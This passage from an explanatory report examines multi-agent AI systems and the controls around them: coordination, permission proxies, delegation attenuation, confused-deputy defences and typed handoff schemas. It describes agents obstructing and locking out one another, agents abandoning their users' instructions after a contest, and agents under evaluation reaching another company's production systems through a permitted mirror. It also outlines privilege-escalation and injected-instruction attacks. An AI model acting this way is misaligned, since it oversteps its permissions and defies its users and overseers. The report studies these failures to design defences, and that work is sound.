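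A broader review, Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), supports the cautious version of their claim. Jarmak drew on 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, such as in file retrieval or the handling of stored state. Jarmak also found that an improvement in one layer often fails to reach the final result, so a new control, like a new model, may not make the whole system more reliable.

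### What a newer model changes

The third step needs experiments that keep the design fixed and change the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several. In one, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic repeated the experiment with five of its models and three prompts. The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together, the second prescribed the types of team, and the third made one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

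The results depended heavily on the model and little on the prompts. Anthropic compared the models by tracking pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only once someone merges them into the shared code. In the largest swarms, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 merged their work while also sharing files with other agents.

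This seriously weakens the third step. A coordination failure that was severe in one generation of models had largely disappeared in the next, although nobody had changed the design. However, this isn't a fair comparison of models and controls, because a prompt that appoints a chief executive is only an instruction. A designer could have made the older models work roughly as Opus 4.8 did by itself, for instance by giving each agent an isolated workspace and a fixed set of files. Smoother merging also didn't make the games worth playing, since every game had an inscrutable interface and a steep learning curve, whichever model and prompt produced it.

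Anthropic's second experiment uses a hidden profile, a test from research on human groups. Four agents choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but individual agents also hold facts nobody else has, which should outweigh the shared ones. The group succeeds if the agents holding these decisive facts share them and the others give them enough weight. Anthropic ran 400 trials per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time.

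This result can support either side. Moving to a stronger model more than doubled the success rate with the structure of the group unchanged, so the model plainly matters. But giving one agent all the facts worked better than switching to the stronger model, and it worked for the weaker models too. A designer can only do this when one agent is able and allowed to see everything.

### Failures that persist across models

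Defenders of the third step can reply that some failures persist when the model changes. Even the Mythos 5 groups failed in about 15% of cases that a fully informed agent would almost always have solved. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence, partly because its more capable models were not always more cooperative when agents had conflicting goals. The missing source checks that Shekkizhar and colleagues found in 2026 systems also support this reply.

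Failures that persist across models could still come from the models rather than the design. Ishfaq and Melo found coordination failures in MAST traces from four model families (GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama) that all ran in the same framework, MetaGPT. The framework could explain these failures, but Ishfaq and Melo suggest that the models may share a weakness. In studies they cite, models correctly answered more than 80% of questions about a shared task, but fewer than 40% of questions that required them to work out what a partner knew. If this weakness causes the coordination failures, better training might fix them.

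Of 242 traces with a coordination failure, 39 clearly showed this weakness, with one agent acting without taking account of what another knew or intended. Many of the others lacked enough evidence to tell, so 39 is not a reliable estimate of how often the weakness matters. It does suggest that no single gap in the models explains most coordination failures. A small attempt to train the weakness away was inconclusive because the training hardly changed the model.

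The third step is therefore too strong. Better models have removed some coordination failures and reduced others, and it would be rash to name one that no future model could avoid. There is still a more modest case for controls, because an engineer can't know in advance which failures the next model will fix, and a control of the kind defined earlier holds whichever model is running. The value of that depends on how much harm a failure would do. A group of agents that picks the worse property 15% of the time may be acceptable as an adviser, but few shop owners would accept a 15% chance of a bad deployment.

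### Using fewer agents

Some failures arise only because there are many agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Using a single agent would have prevented this, and a cap on each agent's requests might have too.

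*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of teams with single agents. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, with the same tools, prompts and overall step budget for teams and single agents. It includes four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program joins together, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debate as peers, and a hybrid of the last two.

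On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely, as those on five of the six benchmarks show. The percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as an 81% increase.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
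| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to whether the task divides into separate parts. For a financial question, one agent can read regulatory news while a second studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, in that order. One team assigned an agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Their discussion used up budget that a single agent spent on the task.

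They also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, more agents have a small positive effect (0.040) that shrinks as the single agent's success rises (by 0.236 for each standard deviation). The two cancel at 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to about 45%. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be far from 45%. The sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, also fits the rule poorly. Single agents succeeded on only 34.4% of its tasks, which is below the threshold, yet teams under an orchestrator did 19% worse.

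If the rule is even roughly right, it complicates the argument about models, because single agents will pass the threshold on more tasks as models improve. There will then be no reason to use a team on those tasks, and without a team there are no coordination failures.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database, and a policy adviser. Its text limit was about four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation required. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In two of the combinations, the single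 agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

The team often ran out of budget before it finished, and those conversations account for about three quarters of the total loss. Yang and Shi therefore removed the limit in the three combinations where a single agent scored lowest. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, in one case by using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team scored higher only once, by 10 points, when Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer.

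These results are hard to generalise because the orchestrator wrote orders for the database agent without seeing the definitions of the database tools. Only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. Yang and Shi found that showing the orchestrator the definitions partly fixed the problem, but they tried this on only a handful of tasks and didn't repeat the main experiment. The team of agents may have lost mainly because of this poor interface, in which case the study is a better argument for careful interfaces than against teams. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, which also limits how far the results generalise.

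Yang and Shi's survey of other comparisons nevertheless suggests the same conclusion. In Tran and Kiela's work, for example, a single agent with the same thinking budget as a team was the best or tied for the best at every budget except the smallest. Yang and Shi observe that reports of large gains from teams rarely hold computation equal.

### When many agents help

The search for software flaws is easy to divide, and the alternative to a coordinated team is many agents that don't communicate, rather than a single agent. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the same projects.

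With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. But about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The swarm's advantage may therefore come more from its freedom to search anywhere than from coordination through the forum.

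Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found flaws that the other missed, and a security team might reasonably run both. The choice of model also mattered, since a swarm on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. Agents in this task don't depend on each other's work, so if one overlooks a bug, the others can continue. By contrast, a shop's checkout page breaks when the pricing code behind it is wrong.

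Using a single agent removes failures that arise between agents, but even where it outperforms a team, it can't clarify an unclear task or supply a missing check. In Yang and Shi's 13 combinations, single agents still failed in 588 of 1,950 conversations. In 126 of these, the agent made none of the database changes that the task required, and in 55 it made a change that it should not have made. Of those 55, 40 came from GPT-5 nano, one of the weakest models in the study, although wrongful changes did not become a detectably smaller share of failures as models grew more capable. The three-agent team, whose policy adviser could recommend against a change but not stop it, made 43 wrongful changes.

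## Role boundaries

The policy adviser in Yang and Shi's team had a role only in the sense of a job description. Engineers also use "role" to mean the decisions an agent is allowed to make, or the tools and data it can access.

### Persona, authority and permission

| Sense of "role" | Example from the shop | Is it a control? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The reviewer's prompt describes a careful senior engineer. | No, because the model can drift out of character. |
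| Authority | Only the reviewer may declare a change finished. | Only if a program ignores the same declaration from other agents. |
| Permission | The coders can edit code but can't call the deployment tool. | Yes, if a program outside the model enforces it on every route. |

Authority is the hardest of the three to classify because it can look structural when it isn't. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that only senior agents could end a conversation, but the details they published were new prompts. The chief executive's prompt gives it "the authority to make final decisions and terminate conversations when appropriate". If a junior agent had announced the end of a discussion, those prompts could not have kept it open. The program that runs the conversation could enforce the rule by discarding end signals from any agent except the chief executive.

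Permission is the easiest of the three to enforce outside the model, because every tool call already passes through an ordinary program.

### How a program enforces permissions

The tool-selection experiment by Uppala used a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. It works in four steps:

1. An administrator tags each tool with a domain, such as payments or analytics, and writes a policy file listing the domains each role may use.
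2. Each agent carries a signed token that states its role. An agent can't change its role by writing that it is the chief financial officer.
3. When an agent requests its list of tools, the proxy returns only those in the permitted domains.
4. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the role again before passing the call on.

Filtering the list typically took about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply.

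Models chose a forbidden tool 48.5% to 68.5% of the time with no guidance, 4.0% to 37.0% with the permitted tools listed in the prompt, and 0% with the filter. *Subjects, Not Authors* misreports the first range as the result of "prompt-only control", and the abstract of Uppala's own paper makes a similar mistake, stating that models behaved this way even when explicitly told not to. These errors make prompts look much weaker than they were. Prompts were less effective against false claims of rank, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool in 22% of tasks that included such a claim, even with the list in its prompt, compared with 12% of tasks that asked for the forbidden operation directly.

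Hiding forbidden tools doesn't make a model choose well among the rest. In the follow-up that let models decline, Llama still called a tool for 71% of the requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Filtering also changed results on 140 permitted requests, raising Llama's success rate from 77.9% with the prompt alone to 82.1% but lowering Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy never refused a legitimate call, and Uppala attributes the differences to the change in visible tools. Developers who add a filter should therefore test ordinary tasks as well as forbidden ones.

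Many products set permissions more coarsely. Under the Model Context Protocol, each server offers a set of tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that the typical host program shows the model every tool a server advertises, so approving a server means approving all its tools, including any it adds later. If the shop's owner connects a code-hosting server so that the reviewer can read changes, the reviewer may also gain the power to merge them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that even a list of approved servers is "advisory until it is locked", and locking it requires settings that the organisation manages centrally.

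Permissions can cover data as well as tools. *Subjects, Not Authors* tested a rule that certain fields in trade documents must not reach the model. When only the prompt stated the rule, the fields reached the model in all 105 cases, because an instruction can't stop data from arriving. When a program applied the rule to the tool's results, the fields never reached the model. But the program recognised protected data by field name, so sensitive values elsewhere in the documents got through in all seven cases that tested this.

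The paper also acknowledges that checking one action at a time can't catch a forbidden result made up of permitted steps. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was evaluating agents without direct internet access. The agents communicated with one another through a software mirror they were allowed to reach, and eventually got into another company's production systems.

### Rights that shrink with delegation

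The shop's planner assigns work to the coders, and a coder might start another agent to write tests. If each new agent receives a full copy of its parent's rights, the original role's boundary offers little protection. The standard remedy is attenuation, a rule that an agent can pass on its own rights, in full or narrowed, but never widen them.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) states the rule exactly. An agent with grant Gₚ may create a child grant G꜀ only if all of these hold:

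- purpose(G꜀) ⪯ purpose(Gₚ)
- labels(G꜀) ⊆ labels(Gₚ)
- operations(G꜀) ⊆ operations(Gₚ)
- sinks(G꜀) ⊆ sinks(Gₚ)
- depth(G꜀) < depth(Gₚ)

The symbol ⪯ means "the same as or narrower than", and ⊆ means "contained in". Labels are the kinds of data the agent may use, sinks are the places it may send results, and depth limits how many more times agents can pass the grant on. In the paper's example, an orchestrator may summarise a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to internal systems. It can create a formatting agent that may only transform the text and send it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent starts.

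*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that no chain of such grants can exceed the original one, because each grant stays within the one before it. The proof's assumptions are difficult to meet in practice. Each credential must list the actual rights, not just a name such as "editor", and the program that checks it must be able to evaluate them. Agents that share a limit must also draw on it one at a time, because two coders that each check a $100 budget at the same moment could spend $200.

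The verifier must check the whole chain of delegations. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the grant it passes on, and the verifier works back from the last agent to the first. At each link, it checks that the signature is valid, that the rights were narrowed, and that the grant hasn't been revoked. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, can record a chain of delegations but doesn't force the rights to narrow at each step.

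Attenuation limits an agent's rights to those of its parent, which may be far more than the task needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that each agent pass on only the resources its sub-task requires. In some systems a language model decides what those are, as the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, and the cryptography then only prevents the chosen rights from growing. *DelegateGuard*'s conditions would also let a parent pass on every tool it has, provided the depth falls by one. The planner's own rights therefore matter most, because they limit every agent below it.

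### The confused deputy

Suppose the coders can't deploy but the planner can. Coder B could ask the planner to deploy, perhaps only to finish its task. The planner's role permits the call, so the check passes, and an agent without deployment rights has caused a deployment. Attenuation doesn't help, because Coder B only makes a request and delegates no rights to the planner.

This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions rather than the user's. In Hardy's account, the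 compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants access to it. Users would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

Capabilities are harder to apply when the deputy is a language model, because a model reads requests from many sources in one stream of text and may not keep them apart. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for examining two records at each tool call. One shows who gave authority to whom, and the other where the content behind the action came from.

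Mandatory access control, in which the system sets rules that agents can't waive for each other, uses the second kind of record. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called SEAgent. It labels each agent as trusted or unverified and each tool by sensitivity, then records every message and tool call as a link in a graph. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many trusted agents lie between. In the paper's example, an unverified search agent asks a trusted home-control agent to unlock the front door. The home-control agent is allowed to unlock it, but SEAgent blocks the call because the request came from an unverified agent.

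The evidence for this defence is thin. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so they demonstrated the defence on a case study. Their 0% attack success rates on benchmarks were measured against other attacks, mainly malicious text in tool results or stored documents. In single-agent tests, SEAgent wrongly blocked 5% of the harmless tasks that needed three or more tools and none of the simpler ones. Ji and colleagues switched off the labels and rules for the multi-agent tests because the tools were simulated, so the share of legitimate cooperation between agents that the rules would block is unknown.

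The owner also has to write rules covering every action that should be blocked, because SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers. The rule about unverified agents wouldn't stop Coder B, because the shop trusts all four of its agents. The owner would need a separate rule for deployment requests that start with a coder.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

The agents in Anthropic's conflicting-goals experiment had almost no boundaries. Three copies of the same model each had to translate a program on a shared machine into a different programming language. They had administrator rights on the machine, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

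Agents running on every model tested soon treated the others' interference as deliberate and began to obstruct them. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent shutting the others out, or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In some of those truces, an agent had first won by force and then reversed its actions. Anthropic notes that a more capable agent can also take forceful action sooner.

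The obvious missing boundary is a limit on permissions, since an agent without administrator rights could not have removed another's access. But all three agents would still have needed to change the same program, and they could have kept replacing each other's work. Letting only one agent change it would have prevented that too, but would have decided the conflict in advance and left two users with nothing. Narrower permissions would probably have contained the conflict without resolving it, though Anthropic didn't repeat the experiment to test this.

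Resolving the conflict required someone with the authority to choose the programming language. The task gave no one that authority, so this was a specification failure as much as a coordination failure. Some agents recognised this and asked for a human. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Anthropic counts this as a truce, though the users who had asked for the losing languages might disagree.

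### Whether role violations are too rare to matter

Disobeying a role accounted for only 0.5% of failures in the April 2025 version of MAST and 1.5% in the later version, which is one objection to spending effort on role boundaries.

These figures count only failures of correctness and completion, because Cemri and colleagues deliberately excluded security. An agent that reads payroll files it doesn't need but still gives the right answer is not counted. MAST also classifies some problems of authority under other failure modes. For example, when ChatDev's chief product officer agent closed discussions too early, the failure was classed as premature termination, which is more common. The systems in MAST were also single teams, whereas Shekkizhar and colleagues match role disobedience to a failure they call "environment probing" and judge that failure more acute when agents work for different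 people.

Role violations may not be rare. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran ChatDev on 500 programming tasks with each of two small, old models. An agent overstepped its role at least once in ten turns in 46.4% of tasks with Qwen2.5 7B and 43.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. These figures don't contradict MAST, which reports shares of failures rather than shares of tasks.

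Zhou and colleagues then trained the models to stay in role, which cut the rates to 8.4% and 0.2%. On a second set of tasks, the training raised a software quality score only from 0.68 to 0.69 for Qwen and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Llama. The score averages whether the code is complete, whether it compiles and how closely it resembles the request, so it could miss some benefits. Still, the result supports part of the objection. Agents often step out of role without doing much harm, and a designer who wants better output should probably work on something else first.

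The case for permissions is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often violations happen. A coder agent that deploys without approval once in a thousand jobs would barely affect MAST's failure counts, but that one deployment could cost the company a lot of money. But there is little direct evidence from working teams. *Maat* (2026), a system that checks declared role boundaries with fixed rules, acknowledges that its public evidence on them is limited.

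### Information that narrow roles hide

A more serious objection is that dividing the work also divides the knowledge. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, a supervisor agent held a user's passwords and a phone agent held the instructions for the phone service. The supervisor supplied an email address as the username. The phone agent's instructions showed that the username should be a phone number, but the agent reported only that the login had failed, and the attempts kept failing. A single agent with both might have spotted the mistake at once. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, one agent with all the facts likewise did better than any group that had to pool them.

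Estimates of how often agents withhold information vary with the task. Withholding makes up about 1% of failures in the later version of MAST. Pitre and colleagues found poor information sharing in only 29 of 456 debates with communication failures, but every debater had the same question, so there was little to withhold. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) included tasks that split the facts between agents, and a judging model found withholding in 18.5% of conversations. After training that rewarded useful communication, the figure was 18.7%, although the agents ignored each other less often. The models were small, so stronger ones might have learned more.

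The objection is strongest against roles that limit what agents can read. A designer can often avoid the problem by restricting what agents can do while still letting them read widely. Coder B, for example, could have read-only access to the pricing file and might then notice that prices were now in pence. Coder B might still not look, but it would no longer depend on Coder A to mention the change.

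An agent with broad read access can reveal anything it has read, as the software vendor's agent did when it told a client about a confidential review. What it reads may also contain instructions meant to mislead it, so an agent that reads widely and can also deploy code or make payments is an attractive target for attackers. The benefit of broad access probably outweighs these risks for the shop's code but may not for customer records, so the owner may have to accept that some agents will work with less information.

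## Typed tool interfaces and structured handoffs

A role boundary can stop a coder from calling the deployment tool, but it doesn't control the contents of the calls and messages the coder is allowed to send. When Coder A switched from pounds to pence, "2000" was still a valid number, and nothing in the data gave the unit. A typed interface also restricts the contents by declaring the form that a tool call or message must take, and a program rejects anything that doesn't fit.

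### How a program checks a call

Engineers call the declared form a schema. It lists the fields that a call must contain and the values that each field may take. Calls are usually in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Suppose the shop has a tool that texts customers about late orders. Its schema might require a `phone` field containing a phone number and an `order_id` field containing a whole number. A call then goes through four steps:

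1. The model writes the call as text.
2. A program splits the text into fields and compares each one with the schema.
3. If everything fits, the program runs the tool.
4. If something doesn't fit, the program runs nothing and returns an error that names the faulty field, so that the model can try again.

Retries need a limit, or an agent may resubmit the same faulty call until the money runs out. In an experiment on handoffs, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Signed but Not Safe*, 2026) allowed one repair attempt. The agent received its previous answer and a list of the requirements it had broken. If its second answer also failed, the system took no action.

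Some systems prevent malformed calls instead of rejecting them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe how constrained decoding changes those probabilities:

p_new(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ) × valid(xₜ)

Here p(xₜ) is the model's probability for the next token, given the text so far, and valid(xₜ) is 1 if the token is allowed at that point and 0 if it isn't. A token that would break the schema therefore has no chance of appearing, which prevents malformed calls, although a call that fits the schema can still be wrong.

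### Four levels of checking

A program can check a call at four levels, and each level catches mistakes that the previous one misses.

| Level | What the program checks | A text-message call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The text is valid JSON and has the required fields. | The closing bracket is missing. |
| Type | Each value is of the declared kind. | `phone` contains an email address. |
| Reference | The record exists. | The shop has no order 1042. |
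| Meaning | It is the right record for this task. | Order 1042 exists, but another customer placed it. |

Checking a call's form and types requires only the call and the schema. Many developers check only form, or declare nearly every field as a string, which allows any sequence of characters and so hardly checks type at all. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) separates "format constraints", which fix only the layout of an answer, from "validity constraints", which also encode the possible answers. A closed list of tool names is a simple validity constraint. In Yang and Shi's customer-service team, such a list would have rejected every order that named a nonexistent tool.

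A reference check needs a lookup in the shop's database, and the result can go out of date if somebody cancels the order a moment later. Checks of meaning are the hardest because they depend on the task. A designer can sometimes turn one into a rule, such as by having the program compare the phone number in the tool call with the one on the order. But if a customer with two late orders writes only "where is my parcel?", no rule can establish which order the customer means.

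### A handoff schema for the shop

The same checks work on messages between agents, which are otherwise usually free text. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI applications, documents how free text loses required field names. Its orchestrator passes work to a coding agent through two free-text fields, `task` and `context`, and the coding agent sees only what the orchestrator writes there. The finished program must use the required names exactly, and the orchestrator knows them or can find them out, but nothing requires it to include them in the message.

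The benchmark separates three causes of a wrong field name: the orchestrator had the name but didn't pass it on, the orchestrator never obtained it, or the coding agent received it and still made a mistake. A required field in the handoff directly addresses the first cause and may expose the second, since the orchestrator would have nothing to put there, but it does little about the third.

In the shop, the planner's handoff to a coder might have this schema:

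```
task_id:         an open task on the planner's list
request_key:     text, unique to this request
assigned_to:     coder_a | coder_b
base_version:    a version that exists in the repository
price_unit:      pence | pounds
combine_codes:   yes | no | undecided
minimum_price:   whole number | undecided
decision_owner:  shop_owner | planner
max_handoffs:    whole number from 0 to 5
notes:           free text
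```

The program checks `task_id` and `base_version` by looking them up, and most of the other fields by type. If `combine_codes` is "undecided", the program sends the question to the decision owner instead of sending the work to a coder. A field that accepted only "yes" or "no" would push the planner to guess. If the coders use the same schema for messages to each other, Coder A can no longer leave out a price's unit, but it can still state the wrong one.

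Three of these fields follow *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which puts such rules in the handoff schema rather than in prompts. A named decision owner may make changes, while other agents may only propose them. The request key lets the receiver recognise a repeated message, so a retry doesn't do the same work twice. A limit on handoffs stops two agents from passing a task back and forth forever.

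Some message schemas check much less. The sample schema in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a closed list of eight message types, such as "request", "reject" and "failure", but the content is free text. A program could use this schema to route every "failure" message, but not to check whether a price in the content is in pence.

### Three failures that a type might have caught

The failed login described under role boundaries is the clearest case for types in the traces that Cemri and colleagues published. The phone service's documentation described the `username` field as "Your account phone_number", but the interface did not enforce this and let an email address through. The service then returned "Invalid credentials", which could also have meant a wrong password. A phone-number type would have rejected the email address before the login and identified the faulty field.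 The supervisor had the user's contact details, so it could probably have supplied the number at once.

In another trace, the task was to give five stars to every song in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked for an access token, which is a temporary credential that a service issues after a login. The supervisor searched the stored passwords for one and used a password as the token. Both are strings of arbitrary characters, so a check on their format might not tell them apart. A stricter type would accept only a value that the login tool had returned during the current session, which the program could check against a record of issued tokens. The program could also keep the token itself and give the agents a label for it, much like the capabilities that Hardy proposed.

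The third trace is a maths problem in which Scarlett buys an aquarium for $10, two bags of rocks at $2.50 each, three pieces of coral at $2 each, fish food for $2, and 20 fish at a price the problem never gives. The agent wrote `fish_cost = 20.00` in its code and answered $43. A type that separates counts from amounts of money would have blocked that line, because a count of fish becomes a dollar amount only when the program multiplies it by a price per fish. The type could not have produced a correct answer, because that price was missing.

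The fish example also has a weakness that the login example doesn't, because the agent wrote the code itself. It could have passed the check by labelling the 20 as dollars or inventing a price of $1 per fish. Chen and colleagues use a rule that would make this harder. Their orchestrator must include an exact quotation with each requirement it extracts from a request, and the program discards the requirement if the quotation isn't in the request. An agent that had to quote the price of the fish would find no price to quote, though it might still quote "20 fish" and carry on.

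### A word game that no type catches

Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev to write a standard version of Wordle, in which players guess a five-letter word that changes daily. ChatDev wrote a game with a small, fixed list of words. The researchers then explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a new random word each day. The new program still had a fixed list, along with some new errors.

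Every entry in such a list can be a proper five-letter word, so the data would pass checks of form, type and reference, but the requirement is about how the program behaves from one day to the next. A designer could add a field called `word_changes_daily`, but a coder that misunderstood the task could fill in "yes" and hand over the same game. A verifier has to run the game or read its code.

### Contracts at handoffs

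Type checks can miss violations of rules specific to a job. For example, a discount of 40% is a valid percentage, but it is wrong if the customer's contract allows at most 10%. A handoff contract records such limits so that a program can check each message against them without judging the work as a whole.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this adds to plain structure. In their tasks, an orchestrator read a business request with two mandatory requirements and handed the work to two workers and a merging agent, which made the final decision. One version of the handoff was free text, and another listed the requirements in JSON. A third added a formula for each requirement, such as a limit on the sum of two settings, and a program checked the final decision against the formulas. The table gives the results for 48 tasks on a small model, Qwen3-8B, when nobody tampered with the messages.

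| Handoff | Correct decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON, unchecked | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Checked formulas, written by the orchestrator | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Checked formulas, supplied correctly by the researchers | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Moving the requirements into JSON made little difference. Checking them prevented most of the bad decisions, but mainly by refusing to decide, and the number of correct decisions didn't change. A refusal may be much better than a mistake when the decision is about a payment, but for the shop's discount codes it might only mean that the owner has to do the work. The last row suggests that the remaining violations occurred because the orchestrator got some formulas wrong and the program enforced them as written.

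The benefit also depends on the model. With gpt-oss-20b, the checked handoff led to four violations in 36 tasks and unchecked JSON led to one. With gemma-4-12b, the figures were six and three. These differences are too small to show that checking did harm, but checking can prevent few violations when the model rarely breaks requirements.

### The evidence from Maat

*Maat* describes a commercial system that applies contracts at the handoffs of longer workflows. It compares each handoff with an "anchor", a versioned record of what the workflow may do, and uses no language model in its checks. Its seven gates cover:

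- the validity of the plan
- the completeness and form of each handoff
- how thoroughly to check
- whether agents keep to their roles
- whether agents are still working properly
- when to cut off an agent that keeps failing
- whether names, identifiers and values stay the same from one handoff to the next

Business rules, such as limits on discounts and payouts, apply in addition to these gates. In one insurance test, an €810 claim had become €1,310 by the time it was due for payment, and the system blocked the payment.

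The evaluation ran 522 trials across six simulated workflows, each with 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests placed errors in data that the agents treated as reliable, then compared unguarded runs with runs that the system could halt, using a seven-point score calculated by a program. The first version of the paper reported gains in all six workflows, but some of the scoring programs had given full marks to early halts even when the agents' work was correct.

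A later manual review of all 94 halts found that 45 stopped a planted error, 13 stopped a genuine error that had not been planted, one was a reasonable request for help, and 35 were false alarms. The corrected paper reports the score change in two ways, which differ in how they treat halts that the scoring could not tie to a verified error.

| Workflow | Change leaving out unexplained halts | Change counting them as failures | False alarms |
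|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to invoice | +29.1% | −15.9% | 8 of 20 halts |
| Hospital triage | +11.1% | −60.8% | 17 of 22 |
| Software development | +0.8% | −23.1% | 3 of 7 |
| Process discovery | +7.7% | +7.7% | 0 of 5 |
| E-commerce | +10.6% | +8.3% | 1 of 18 |
| Health insurance | +19.1% | −21.1% | 6 of 22 |

The first column of changes makes the system look better than it was. It leaves out most of the system's own mistakes and counts halting a faulty job as a full success, even though the customer still has no invoice. The hospital figure is based on only 9 of 25 pairs of runs. The second column is closer to what a company would have experienced with this version of the system, which would have made four of the six workflows worse.

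The false alarms came from faults in the checks and their settings, not from the model. In 22 cases, a failure record left over from earlier trials had switched the system to its strictest setting, where it overlooked source information that the agents had supplied. In another eight, the system treated legitimate empty answers, such as a patient having no declared allergies, as missing data. In one case, it read transaction counts as tax rates. The developer has since fixed these faults and tested the fixes on saved outputs, but has not reported a new live run.

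The paper also matches its mechanisms to six MAST modes: disobeying the task, disobeying a role, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, premature termination, and missing verification. It describes this coverage as conceptual, and the trials didn't measure whether any of these failures became less common. A mechanism can match a mode without preventing every case of it. For example, the proposed remedy for withheld information is to require certain fields, which works only for information the designer knew to ask for. In the login case, the designer would have needed to include a field for the username format.

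Software development, the workflow most like the shop's, gained almost nothing even on the generous measure. According to the paper, this is because the agents repeatedly went back to the original specification, so they could often correct a bad handoff themselves.

### Format errors and weaker reasoning

Strict formats can themselves cause failures. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested AgentVerse, a method in which a model first recruits a team by listing a set number of agents in a required format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, format errors caused 53% of the failures on a test of general knowledge and 57% on a maths test, and the rest were wrong answers. Constrained decoding can now prevent most format errors of this kind, and checking the format takes almost no time. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) reported that validating a simple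 contract on deadlines and budgets took 0.45 microseconds.

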